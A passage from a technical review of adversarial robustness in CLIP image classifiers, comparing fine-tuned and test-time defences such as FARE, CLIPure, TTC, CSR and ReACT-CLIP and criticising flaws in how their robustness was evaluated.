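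The idea came from an experiment in which the researchers replaced plain CLIP's layers one after another with FARE's. On Caltech256, replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from zero to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention layer as well raised it to 80.7%, and the deeper layers added little. On Flowers102, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The researchers concluded that robustness arises mostly in the first layers, and that fine-tuning the deeper ones mainly damages CLIP's general knowledge.

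R-Adapt's clean accuracy is credible, since it doesn't depend on an attack and the frozen network changes little, but its robust accuracy is not, because the same attack barely affected models with known weaknesses. In the R-Adapt tests, an attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered TeCoA's accuracy only from 49.6% to 48.2%. In the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, it fell from 54.2% to 31.9%. FARE kept 52.8% under attack in the R-Adapt tests and 32.4% in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. The two groups used different sets of datasets, but that can hardly explain why an attack removes one point instead of 22.

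Other results also cast doubt on the reported robustness. The figure labelled AutoAttack comes from only one of its four attacks, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. FAB left undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255, although doubling the budget should break more images. If the figures were right, R-Adapt would have 64.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, more than the Swin-L that Liu and colleagues trained adversarially for 300 epochs. A fault in the attack code is more likely than R-Adapt setting a record with 2,000 training images. The 57.2% is therefore a very loose upper bound, and the layer-replacement results, which used attacks from the same code, need repeating too. An easy first check would be to run the attack on the public FARE weights and see whether it reproduces the published 32.4%.

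### Adversarial training from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from a network without robust features. The alternative is to use attacked images throughout pretraining, but Nie, Zhang and colleagues say this typically takes too much computation. For comparison, the first stage of the web-scale training behind Wang, Li and colleagues' ImageNet record used about 2,000 times as many images as FARE's two passes through ImageNet.

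On ImageNet, their ViT-L/16, which is about the size of the TeCoA and FARE networks, was 5 points more accurate than TeCoA on clean images and 18 points more robust, though its robustness was tested with a weaker attack. Its later training used ImageNet, so these results are not zero-shot either, and they do not show how much accuracy such a network would keep on Stanford Cars or EuroSAT.

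## CLIPure: a zero-shot defence whose results were corrected

Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images lowers its clean accuracy on most other datasets. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) proposed leaving CLIP's weights unchanged and instead purifying the image's embedding just before CLIP compares it with the class sentences. They reported robust accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, both of which would have been records. They have since found that a software setting had disabled their attack. One version of the method turned out to have almost no robustness, and the other fell to 0.1% under BPDA, an attack that replaces a purifier's gradient with a simple substitute.

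### Moving the embedding towards a neutral prompt

A purifier needs a measure of how typical an input is. Zhang and colleagues used the embedding b of "a photo of a.", with the class name left out, as a neutral prompt. In practice they average 80 such templates. One version, CLIPure-Cos, uses the cosine similarity between the image embedding z and b as a stand-in for the log-likelihood of z. The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 that produces CLIP image embeddings from text. It gives this model the neutral prompt as the text and, as in likelihood maximisation, treats a small denoising error as a sign of a likely input.

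Both versions then change the embedding to raise its likelihood. Each step separates z into its length r and its direction u, which has length one, and updates the direction:

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\frac{\partial \log p(z)}{\partial u}, \qquad z \leftarrow r\,u$$

They take ten steps with a step size η of 30, and CLIP then classifies the result as usual. They rescale u before every step because CLIP's predictions depend only on direction. Without the rescaling, they struggled to get more than 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

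Zhang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for working on embeddings instead of pixels. They defined purification risk as the divergence between the purification process and the attack process, and derived a lower bound for it:

$$\mathcal{R}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2\Delta t\,\lVert\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert^2\big]\;-\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{adv}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ben}}\big)$$

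σ and Δt describe the noise and duration of the attack process, and p_adv and p_ben are the distributions of attacked and clean inputs. The bound is low when the likelihood is smooth and when attacked inputs are easy to tell from clean ones. CLIPure reports that, in attacks on CLIP with 512 ImageNet images, the KL term was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings than for pixels.

This is weak support for the method. A low lower bound on the risk does not mean the risk is low, and an attacked embedding that is easy to spot may still be impossible to repair. The attacked images were also made against plain CLIP, so the attacker had no reason to keep the embeddings looking typical.

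The table gives their original results for CLIP's ViT-L/14, in percent, with running time relative to plain CLIP.

| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust, 8/255 | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust, 4/255 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.0 | 1 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2 | 88.0 | 73.1 | 65.0 | 27.8 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 72.6 | 1.14 |

The Cos version seemed to solve the problem because it needed no training, added 0.05 milliseconds per image, and was more accurate than plain CLIP on clean images. DiffPure took over 6,000 times as long as CLIP in the same timing test. The evaluation used the same two attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues had used on fine-tuned CLIP models.

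### The missing gradient

Zhang and colleagues described their attack as adaptive, with gradients through the whole defence. By the chain rule, that gradient has three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{pure}}}\cdot\frac{\partial z_{\text{pure}}}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

The middle factor measures how the purified embedding changes with the incoming one. Each purification step already uses a gradient, so backpropagating through it requires second derivatives. By default, PyTorch, the software library they used, doesn't record how it computed a gradient, and they hadn't turned on create_graph, the option that keeps this record. Backpropagation therefore stopped at the purified embedding, and Auto-PGD had no usable direction in which to change the pixels.

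Zhang and colleagues explain this in an appendix to the current preprint, which they revised after publishing the paper at ICLR in 2025. For the new evaluation they used Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with a budget of 8/255 and 512 images from each of the 13 zero-shot datasets. The table gives some of the results in percent. The last column gives averages recalculated from the individual results, because two of the printed averages are wrong.

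| Model | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, Square Attack | Stanford Cars clean | Stanford Cars, Square Attack | 13 datasets, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.70 | 4.10 | 80.27 | 0.20 | 3.61 |
| FARE | 95.51 | 3.32 | 80.08 | 0.78 | 3.62 |
| TeCoA | 95.51 | 3.12 | 80.08 | 0.59 | 3.74 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.51 | 3.71 | 80.08 | 1.37 | 3.56 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 93.95 | 74.61 | 77.15 | 71.29 | 59.89 |

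CLIPure-Cos is no more robust than undefended CLIP. CLIPure-Diff keeps 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was 0.1% when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with BPDA. They do not name the dataset for that figure. One image in 512 is 0.2%, so the figure cannot come from 512 images of a single dataset. It is probably one image in 1,000 or an average over several datasets.

The 0.1% is the figure to use for a white-box attacker. The 74.6% applies only to an attacker who sees just the output scores, and it may be too high even then. CLIPure-Diff draws fresh noise for each classification, so some of Square Attack's decisions about which changes to keep will be wrong. CLIP's weights are also public, so an attacker without access to a particular CLIPure-Diff system could compute BPDA gradients on a copy of CLIP and try the resulting images on that system.

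In the same appendix, Zhang and colleagues explain that RDC, the robust diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues, avoids this failure because its code passes the gradient through the purification step unchanged. This keeps the gradient from being cut off, but it is a BPDA approximation, like the one that made GDMP look more robust than it was. If they describe the code correctly, RDC's 75.7% on CIFAR-10 comes from an approximate attack and is probably too high.

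### Why CLIPure-Cos kept its clean accuracy

A step size of 30 is enormous for a vector of length one. Ten such steps might be expected to destroy whatever the embedding says about the picture, yet clean accuracy hardly moved. Zhang and colleagues trace this to a property of cosine similarity: its gradient is always perpendicular to the vector being moved. For non-zero vectors a and b,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},\qquad
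g=\nabla_a\cos(a,b)=\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}\left(\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}-\cos(a,b)\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\right)$$

Multiplying g by a gives

$$g^{\top}a=\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}\left(\frac{b^{\top}a}{\lVert b\rVert}-\cos(a,b)\,\lVert a\rVert\right)=0$$

because the two terms in the bracket are equal by the definition of the cosine. The result also follows without algebra. Making a longer or shorter does not change its angle to b, so the similarity cannot change along a, and its gradient has no component in that direction.

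Each step therefore turns the embedding. If θ is the angle between the image embedding and the neutral prompt, the gradient for a unit-length direction has length sin θ and points towards the prompt. A step of size 30 then turns the embedding by arctan(30 sin θ), which is close to a right angle unless θ is small. For an image embedding that starts with a similarity of 0.20 to the neutral prompt, an angle of 78.5°, the first step turns it by 88.1°, which takes it 9.6° past the prompt. The second step turns it back by 78.7°. In the table, a negative angle means that the embedding is on the far side of the prompt.

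| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle to the neutral prompt | 78.5° | −9.6° | 69.1° | −18.9° | 65.3° | −27.7° | 58.2° |

After ten steps the embedding is back on its original side of the prompt, about 20° from where it began. This swing depends on rescaling the embedding before each step. In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues write the update without the rescaling, and by that formula the embedding would grow longer, turn less with each step, and settle near the prompt.

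Every turn also takes place in the plane that contains the original embedding and the neutral prompt, so the final direction is a mixture of those two. In the example it is 0.87 times the original direction plus 0.35 times the prompt's. The score that CLIP gives to class c, with sentence embedding t_c, becomes

$$0.87\,\cos(z,t_c)+0.35\,\cos(b,t_c)$$

The first term is plain CLIP's score multiplied by a constant. The second term is the same for every picture with the same starting angle. It acts as a small fixed bonus for classes whose sentences resemble the neutral prompt, which may explain why the clean accuracies of CLIPure-Cos and CLIP differ slightly.

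The same arithmetic explains the lack of robustness. Suppose an attack changes a cat photograph so that its similarity is 0.25 to the cat sentence and 0.27 to the dog sentence. If both sentences have a similarity of 0.80 to the neutral prompt, the purified scores are 0.50 for cat and 0.51 for dog, and the answer is still dog. The purifier uses only the embedding that the attacker has already altered, and it returns an embedding close to it. An attack that reduces undefended CLIP's accuracy to zero should therefore work nearly as well on CLIPure-Cos.

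After nine steps, the formula gives the original embedding a weight of −0.47, which roughly reverses CLIP's ranking of the classes, so clean accuracy should collapse for any odd number of steps this large. Anyone with the code could check this in minutes. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the preserved accuracy to the even number of steps.

None of this applies directly to CLIPure-Diff, because the gradient of its likelihood comes from a neural network and can point out of the plane. But Zhang and colleagues got the best results when they added noise at steps 900 to 1,000 of the diffusion process, where a typical noise schedule leaves very little of the original embedding. The diffusion model then has little information for working out what the attack changed.

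### Errors that remain in the correction

The abstract and main results tables of the current preprint still give 91.1% and 72.6%. Readers learn only in the appendix that the attack used to obtain these figures had failed.

The appendix is also inconsistent about CLIPure-Diff. After reporting the 0.1%, Zhang and colleagues write that both versions are vulnerable to BPDA and white-box attacks, but in their closing summary they call CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust" and the new state of the art on the 13 datasets. The summary fits the Square Attack results but not the original paper's threat model, in which the attacker has full access to the defence.

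Two tables, one of them in the same appendix as the 0.1%, still list 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff and 93.5% for CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT. The cut gradient does not obviously explain these two figures, since BPDA replaces the purifier's gradient and should not need the missing record. The first BPDA attack may have had a separate fault, or its code may also have run into the detached step.

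The comparison with fine-tuned CLIP models also looks wrong. The reported clean accuracies of FARE and TeCoA are identical on all 13 datasets and differ from plain CLIP's by at most one image out of 512. The appendix gives 80.08% for both on Stanford Cars, where the real models are 26 points apart. The test most likely loaded ordinary CLIP weights under both names, though Zhang and colleagues have not confirmed this.

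Their robust accuracies fit the same explanation. In the BPDA table, TeCoA has 10.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FARE has 8.5%. These models have no purifier to approximate, so BPDA should amount to ordinary PGD. Square Attack is usually weaker than PGD on an adversarially trained network, but their accuracies under it are only 3.12% and 3.32%. The claim that CLIPure-Diff is more than 15 times as robust as the best fine-tuned model therefore seems to compare it with undefended CLIP.

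The row for CLIPure-Cos also has the same 13 clean accuracies as CLIP. In the original tests, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.9 points higher than CLIP's, a difference that a small bonus for certain classes could produce. An exact match on every dataset suggests that the new test may have run CLIPure-Cos without its purification steps. If so, the 3.71% measures plain CLIP. The conclusion that CLIPure-Cos is not robust would still hold, because it also follows from the geometry, but the exact figure would mean little.

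Zhang and colleagues' other errors are minor. Their text gives 3.32% for CLIPure-Cos on CIFAR-10, which is FARE's figure in their table. They say they stopped testing CLIPure-Cos after CIFAR-10, yet the table has its results for all 13 datasets. The printed averages of 4.74% for TeCoA and 59.30% for CLIPure-Diff should be 3.74% and 59.89%, the figures in the text. They also say they test on ImageNet, but the only ImageNet datasets in the table are ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, which contain drawings, renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes. CLIPure-Cos keeps 6.25% on ImageNet-R and 1.95% on ImageNet-S. The 72.6% on ImageNet itself therefore has no measured replacement.

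### Warning signs in the original results

The original tables already gave good reason for doubt, because robust accuracy was almost as high as clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues presented this as a strength in the conference abstract. On CIFAR-10, the boundary error of CLIPure-Cos was 4.5 points, compared with about 20 for the best adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, it was 3.7 points, compared with 12.9 for the ViT-g/14 of Wang, Li and colleagues.

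The same pattern appeared with all 13 versions of CLIP and similar models tested. Their robust accuracy on ImageNet was 1.8 to 7.1 points below their clean accuracy, although none of them has any robustness without the purifier. The best had 79.3% robust accuracy. When a defence's robust accuracy simply follows the clean accuracy of the model behind it, the attack used to test it was probably ineffective.

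A larger budget also did almost no damage. The next table gives the original averages over the 13 datasets, in percent.

| Model | Clean | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 70.8 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 73.2 | 68.8 | 67.4 |

Doubling the perturbation budget lowered the robust accuracy of TeCoA and FARE by more than ten points each, but lowered that of CLIPure-Cos by only 1.4 points and CLIPure-Diff by 0.7. On Stanford Cars, CLIPure-Diff was slightly more accurate at 4/255 than at 2/255. Zhang and colleagues first attributed this to the random noise in the defence. Noise could explain the 0.4-point rise but not the absence of any real fall, and there were similar small rises on EuroSAT and PCAM. On CIFAR-10, CLIPure-Cos had 91.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 in one table and at 8/255 in another.

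Zhang and colleagues labelled the results AutoAttack but used only its two gradient-based Auto-PGD attacks, which hid the error. Leaving out Square Attack is reasonable for FARE, but for a defence that runs an optimisation loop at test time, it removes the one part of AutoAttack that would have exposed the error. They acknowledge in the appendix that lower robust accuracy under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks would have revealed it. RobustBench did not expose it either, because its rules exclude defences with such a loop.

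An even easier check would have been to generate attacked images for plain CLIP and pass them through the purifier. The gradient of cosine similarity also has a one-line formula, so an attacker can write all ten steps of CLIPure-Cos as ordinary arithmetic and backpropagate through them without any special setting.

### Later comparisons

The conference abstract still gives 91.1% and 72.6%, so readers may quote both figures without the correction. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which proposes a rival purifier, also treats CLIPure as a working defence, including it among the CIFAR-10 baselines with a smaller CLIP network, RN101. The paper reports 68.95% clean accuracy for CLIPure, while plain CLIP with the same network has 78.32%. Under ℓ∞ attacks, CLIPure's accuracy is 62.89% with PGD, 64.26% with AutoAttack and 59.18% with BPDA.

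These figures are much lower than the original claims, but they do not independently confirm that CLIPure is robust. The 59.18% under BPDA is hard to reconcile with the 0.1% in the appendix, even allowing for a different network. The attacks seem weak in general. In the same table, PGD lowers DiffPure's accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 67.58% to 65.98%, whereas Lee and Kim's attack lowered it by 43 points when DiffPure was used with an ordinary WideResNet. Every purifier in the *MANI-Pure* comparison loses ten points or less under any attack, so the ranking is little guide to which of them would withstand a stronger one.

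CLIPure's error came from one line of code, but defences that act on CLIP at test time commonly assume, as CLIPure does, that clean and attacked images differ measurably. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* identifies this assumption as the main weakness of six recent defences of this kind, whose reported robustness failed under basic adaptive attacks.

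## Test-time defences that leave CLIP's weights unchanged

CLIPure belongs to a wider group of defences that act on each image, or on its embedding, while CLIP classifies it. Most need no training and lower clean accuracy by only a few points, and several papers report over 50% robust accuracy. Nearly all of these robust accuracies come from running PGD or Auto-PGD on plain CLIP and then passing the finished images through the defence. The attacker has CLIP's weights but does not know that a defence exists, whereas a white-box attacker would attack the whole defended system. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies below come from attacks on plain CLIP.

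### Counterattacks

Test-time counterattack (TTC), which Xing, Zhao and Sebe published in 2025, turns PGD against the attack. Its detector relies on an effect called false stability: weak random noise moves the embedding of a clean image a little, but often moves the embedding of an attacked image even less. TTC adds weak noise to each image and treats an unusually small movement as a sign of an attack. For a suspicious image x, it then looks for the small change δ that takes the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

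$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_c}\ \lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2$$

As before, φ is CLIP's image network. The standard settings are five PGD steps and a counterattack budget ε_c of 4/255. The search isn't guided towards the correct class. It works if the attacked embedding lies in a small region where CLIP's prediction is wrong, so that leaving the region in almost any direction restores the correct prediction.

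In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) attribute TTC's weakness under strong attacks partly to its starting point, φ(x), which is itself corrupted and so guides the counterattack poorly. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, TTC's robust accuracy was 78.8% after a single PGD step at 1/255 but 26.3% after 100 steps at 4/255. Their own method, MAC, counterattacks several distorted copies of the image and averages the predictions, and it had 80.6% robust accuracy under the stronger attack.

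Counterattacking a clean image lowers accuracy because it drives the embedding away from the right answer. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured this in *Beyond False Stability* on eight datasets with a ViT-L/14, using 100 PGD steps at 4/255. Plain CLIP had 76.1% clean accuracy, which fell to 21.3% when TTC counterattacked every image. With TTC's detector switched on, clean accuracy was 61.7% and robust accuracy was 69.7%.

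### When false stability reverses

Malik and colleagues found that false stability holds only for weak noise. As the noise grows, the embeddings of attacked images start to move further than those of clean images, and the gap becomes much wider than the one TTC relies on. Their explanation is that an attack pushes an image into a narrow region of embedding space that depends on exact pixel values. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise moves it out, while a clean image stays within a broad region of similar meaning under both. The reversal also appears with Gaussian noise and with geometric and colour distortions. It largely disappears in FARE and another adversarially trained CLIP, which fits the explanation because adversarial training should remove these narrow regions.

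Their detection rule adds uniform noise n of up to 24/255 to the image and measures how far the embedding moves:

$$\tau(x)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x+n)\rVert_2\;>\;0.85$$

Plain CLIP classifies an image whose embedding moves by 0.6, but the defence acts first if the embedding moves by 1.1. The rule takes one extra pass through the image network and leaves 90.3% of clean images undefended. Replacing TTC's own detector with this rule raised clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left robust accuracy at 69.6%. Malik and colleagues chose the threshold on the same eight datasets they used to measure accuracy, which inflates the results slightly, but the gain was even larger on ImageNet and four of its variants.

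In the same experiments, adding random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no other defence, raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%, which shows how easily noise can disrupt these attacks. However, an attacker who expects the noise can average gradients over it, and noise without denoising defended poorly against such an attack in the web-shop test by Lin and colleagues.

ReACT-CLIP uses the reversal to decide how strongly to correct an image as well as whether to do so. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, measure the embedding's movement under weak noise, d_low, and under stronger noise, d_high. They then set the noise level σ for the correction:

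$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma=0.03+0.042\,r$$

If the movements are 0.2 and 0.5, r is 1.5 and σ is 0.093, or about 24 brightness levels. The method adds that much noise to ten copies of the image and averages their embeddings. It then moves the original embedding towards this average by twice the distance between them. A second score measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change when the image is mildly distorted, and the correction runs only if this score and r add up to at least 0.7.

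### Averaging over many views

An attack tuned to exact pixel positions often becomes less effective when the image is shifted, cropped or flipped. Test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), from 2021, classifies several altered copies of an image and averages the results.

R-TPT weights the copies by how reliable they seem. Suppose CLIP gives an attacked photograph of a cat a 5% probability of being a cat, and gives four altered copies 60%, 55%, 70% and 50%. If dog is the only other class, the plain average of the five is 48% and the answer is dog. If the original counts a quarter as much as each copy, the average is 56% and the answer is cat.

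R-TPT also tunes the prompt, the wording around the class name, which it treats as adjustable numbers. For each image, it changes these numbers to lower the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly CLIP spreads its probability over the classes. In tests by Malik and colleagues, plain averaging gave 55.1% robust accuracy, weighting raised it to 61.6%, and prompt tuning raised it only slightly further, to 61.9%.

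That result also suggests how to attack R-TPT. An attacker could skip the prompt tuning and attack the weighted average directly, which takes about one pass per view. This avoids differentiating through the tuning, which requires second derivatives, the step that went wrong in CLIPure's evaluation.

### Correcting the frequencies

An image combines gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies), which carry its broad shapes, with rapid changes (high frequencies), which carry edges and fine texture. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that about 90% of the gradient of CLIP's loss lies in the middle and high frequencies. Attacks therefore concentrate their changes there, and smoothing an image changes its embedding much more if the image has been attacked.

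Their defence, CSR, works in these steps:

1. It smooths the image to get a copy x_low with mostly low frequencies.
2. It compares the embeddings of the two. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CLIP classifies the original image as usual.
3. Otherwise it takes three gradient steps, within a budget of 4/255, to find a change δ that brings the embedding closer to that of x_low and further from that of x:

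$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\lambda\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x)\big)$$

4. It keeps the best of the images that it tried, and CLIP classifies that one.

The second term resembles TTC's counterattack, and the first gives it a direction. On six general datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, robust accuracy was 44.7% with the second term alone, 51.6% with the first alone and 69.8% with both.

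### A planted detector

Backdoor as Probe (BaP) alters one layer of CLIP's image network, so its weights are not strictly unchanged. A backdoor is normally an attacker's tool, a hidden rule that makes a network respond in a chosen way to a chosen trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, plant one for the defender. They attack 1,000 ImageNet images and find the average shift that this causes in the layer's input. From that shift they build a trigger direction t, using only directions in which clean images vary little. Then they edit the layer's weights W so that anything along t also produces a signal along a chosen output direction y:

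$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\lVert t\rVert^2}$$

With their settings, the lengths of y and t are 40 and 5, so the edit adds a signal eight times the size of the input's component along t. A component of 0.05 adds 0.4, and one of 0.3 adds 2.4, which by itself exceeds the detection threshold of 1.93. For flagged images, BaP takes two steps away from the current embedding, as TTC does, and one step towards activations typical of clean images. Without the TTC-like steps, robust accuracy over 16 datasets was 22.3% instead of 52.3%.

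### What the defences score

The table gives results for a ViT-B/16, in percent. The 1/255 columns use ten steps of PGD. The last column uses 50 steps of Auto-PGD at 4/255, which both papers label AutoAttack. Its values are averages over the 16 datasets, calculated from the published averages for four groups.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | ImageNet clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, 1/255 | 16 datasets, 4/255 |
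|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 88.1 | 0.5 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 63.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 90.0 | 28.2 | 40.9 | 27.8 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| TTE | 85.5 | 29.8 | 66.2 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| R-TPT | 81.6 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 51.0 | 63.3 | 51.2 | 30.5 |
| BaP | 86.8 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 39.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 22.1 |
| CSR | 87.2 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 62.9 | 58.1 | 52.4 |

The CIFAR-10 column uses an eighth of the usual budget and the ImageNet column a quarter. Nie and colleagues report that CSR averages 66.4% at 4/255, but only over the six general datasets. TTE's 7.5% is uncertain because its robust accuracies for two of the four groups are identical, which looks like a copying error. Both papers give the same figures for TTC, TTE and R-TPT and share some authors, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first. BaP may have been tested against a harsher version of Auto-PGD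 than the other defences, one that aims at specific wrong classes.

TTC's robust accuracy at 4/255 ranges from almost zero to 70% across the four papers that tested it:

| Work | Test images | Attack on plain CLIP | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 16 datasets | Auto-PGD, 50 steps | 55.0 | 0.3 |
| Malik and colleagues, ReACT-CLIP | 12 datasets | PGD, 10 steps | 62.6 | 23.3 |
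| Kim and Um | Caltech101 | PGD, 100 steps | 90.5 | 26.3 |
| Malik and colleagues, drift rule | 8 datasets | PGD, 100 steps | 61.7 | 69.7 |

The papers used different datasets and attacks, and at least three different CLIP networks. The highest figure came from the largest network, which was trained on a newer collection of web images. Because of these differences, TTC's robust accuracy in one paper is a poor guide to how it would compare with a defence tested in another.

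### Scores that a worst case could not produce

Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but CSR's accuracy under 50-step PGD at 4/255 is higher than its clean accuracy on three of the four groups of datasets. On scene photographs, for example, it is 43.8% under attack and 39.8% on clean images. Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images carry information about the boundary between classes. That seems right, and it is a flaw in the test, because the attack uses the correct label to choose its direction and a defence that reverses the direction recovers part of the label. Attacks that do not push directly away from the correct label lowered accuracy more. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR's accuracy was 60.1% when Auto-PGD pushed the image away from its correct sentence, 45.0% when it aimed at a particular wrong class, and 47.6% when it used no label.

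ReACT-CLIP has 65.4% clean accuracy over 12 datasets with a ViT-B/32. Its robust accuracy is 58.5% at 1/255, 61.0% at 4/255, 59.9% at 8/255 and 59.8% at 16/255. On ImageNet and four variants, it is 45.8% on clean images and between 41% and 43% at every budget. Other defences with a fixed correction strength fell sharply over the same range, with TTC dropping from 32.4% to 5.5%. Malik and colleagues present this nearly constant accuracy as ReACT-CLIP's main achievement, and it is an advantage against someone who attacks plain CLIP with an unknown budget. But worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The method's detector caught 93.2% of attacked images at 1/255 and 99.8% at 4/255, so accuracy was higher against the larger attacks largely because they were easier to detect, and an attacker who knew this would make a smaller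 change.

The comparisons with fine-tuned models also mix attacks that target the defended model with attacks that don't. In the ReACT-CLIP tests, FARE's robust accuracy at 4/255 is 0.9%, which is plausible only if the attack targeted FARE itself. Its 60-point deficit therefore compares FARE under an attack made for it with ReACT-CLIP under an attack that ignores its defence. In the CSR tests, FARE's accuracy on the general datasets falls only from 66.6% to 65.4% at the same budget, probably because Nie and colleagues tested FARE on images made to attack plain CLIP too. This would also explain the implausibly high figures for fine-tuned models in the R-Adapt paper.

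### An attack that includes the detector

Of these papers, only *Backdoor as Probe* reports an attack on part of the defence. Wang and colleagues ran PGD on the edited network with a penalty for triggering the detector:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f'(x),y\big)-\beta\,\max\big(0,\;p(x)-1.93\big)$$

Here f′ is the edited CLIP, p(x) is the detector's signal and β sets the weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. On ImageNet at 1/255, BaP's robust accuracy was 39.6% when β was 0, 34.0% at 0.01, 27.2% at 0.1 and 34.7% at 1. When β is too large, the attack uses its perturbation budget to avoid detection instead of changing the label.

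The 27.2% is below the 35.8% of Mao and colleagues' TeCoA and the 32.9% of FARE at the same budget, although both had trained on ImageNet images. A better attack would probably lower the 27.2% further, since this one took ten steps and did not differentiate through the correction. Wang and colleagues also report each β separately, but an attacker could try all four on every image and keep whichever worked.

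The same approach applies to the other detectors. CSR and the drift rule send any image that passes their detector to plain CLIP with no correction, so the attacker has to fool plain CLIP and stay under one threshold. For CSR, that means finding a change that misleads CLIP on both the image and its smoothed copy. Smoothing is easy to differentiate, but such a change may be hard to find. Nie and colleagues found that an attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. CSR could therefore keep some robustness at small budgets, but they report no attack designed to evade its detector. They also tested a global colour shift, which survives smoothing and falls outside the ℓ∞ threat model. It cut CSR's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.5% to 3.7%, even though the attack targeted plain CLIP.

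### Does the attacker know about the defence?

Malik and colleagues argue in both papers that a realistic attacker downloads the public CLIP weights and does not know what a particular user has added. The argument has some merit, because many systems share the same CLIP image networks, and an attacker who wants to fool many of them at once has a reason to target plain CLIP. A defence against images made to fool plain CLIP is useful if it is fast and preserves clean accuracy. CSR takes 4.2 milliseconds for a clean image and 26.2 for an attacked one, compared with 3.4 for CLIP alone and 176 for R-TPT.

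Malik and colleagues add that the assumption suits their drift rule because they use the noise only for detection and then apply the defence to the original image. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker who evades the detector faces no defence.

The argument for assuming that the attacker knows the defence is that secrecy is not a property of the classifier. The code for CSR, ReACT-CLIP and MAC is public, and one leak would expose a private defence to every later attack. A defender can fairly keep future random draws secret, as with DiffPure, but not the method. Robust accuracy for TeCoA, FARE and the adversarially trained ImageNet models is already measured against an attacker who knows everything, so a figure from an attack on plain CLIP is not comparable. Attacks that use knowledge of the defence have also broken CLIPure and six similar defences.

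## Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers are about 8 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained classifiers with the same architecture, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers disagree about whether the images themselves make this loss unavoidable or whether it comes from how networks learn from limited data.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

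The best-known argument that the loss is unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a dataset with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in which every input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

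The strong feature x₁ is large and gives the right class with probability p. Each weak feature is almost uninformative by itself because its mean η is tiny compared with its noise, but the average of many weak features is very informative. With 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, this average has an expected value of 0.03 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

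An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift the average of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03, making the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature has a size of 1, so it barely changes. A classifier that uses only the weak features falls from 99.9% clean accuracy to 0.1% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p on both clean and attacked inputs.

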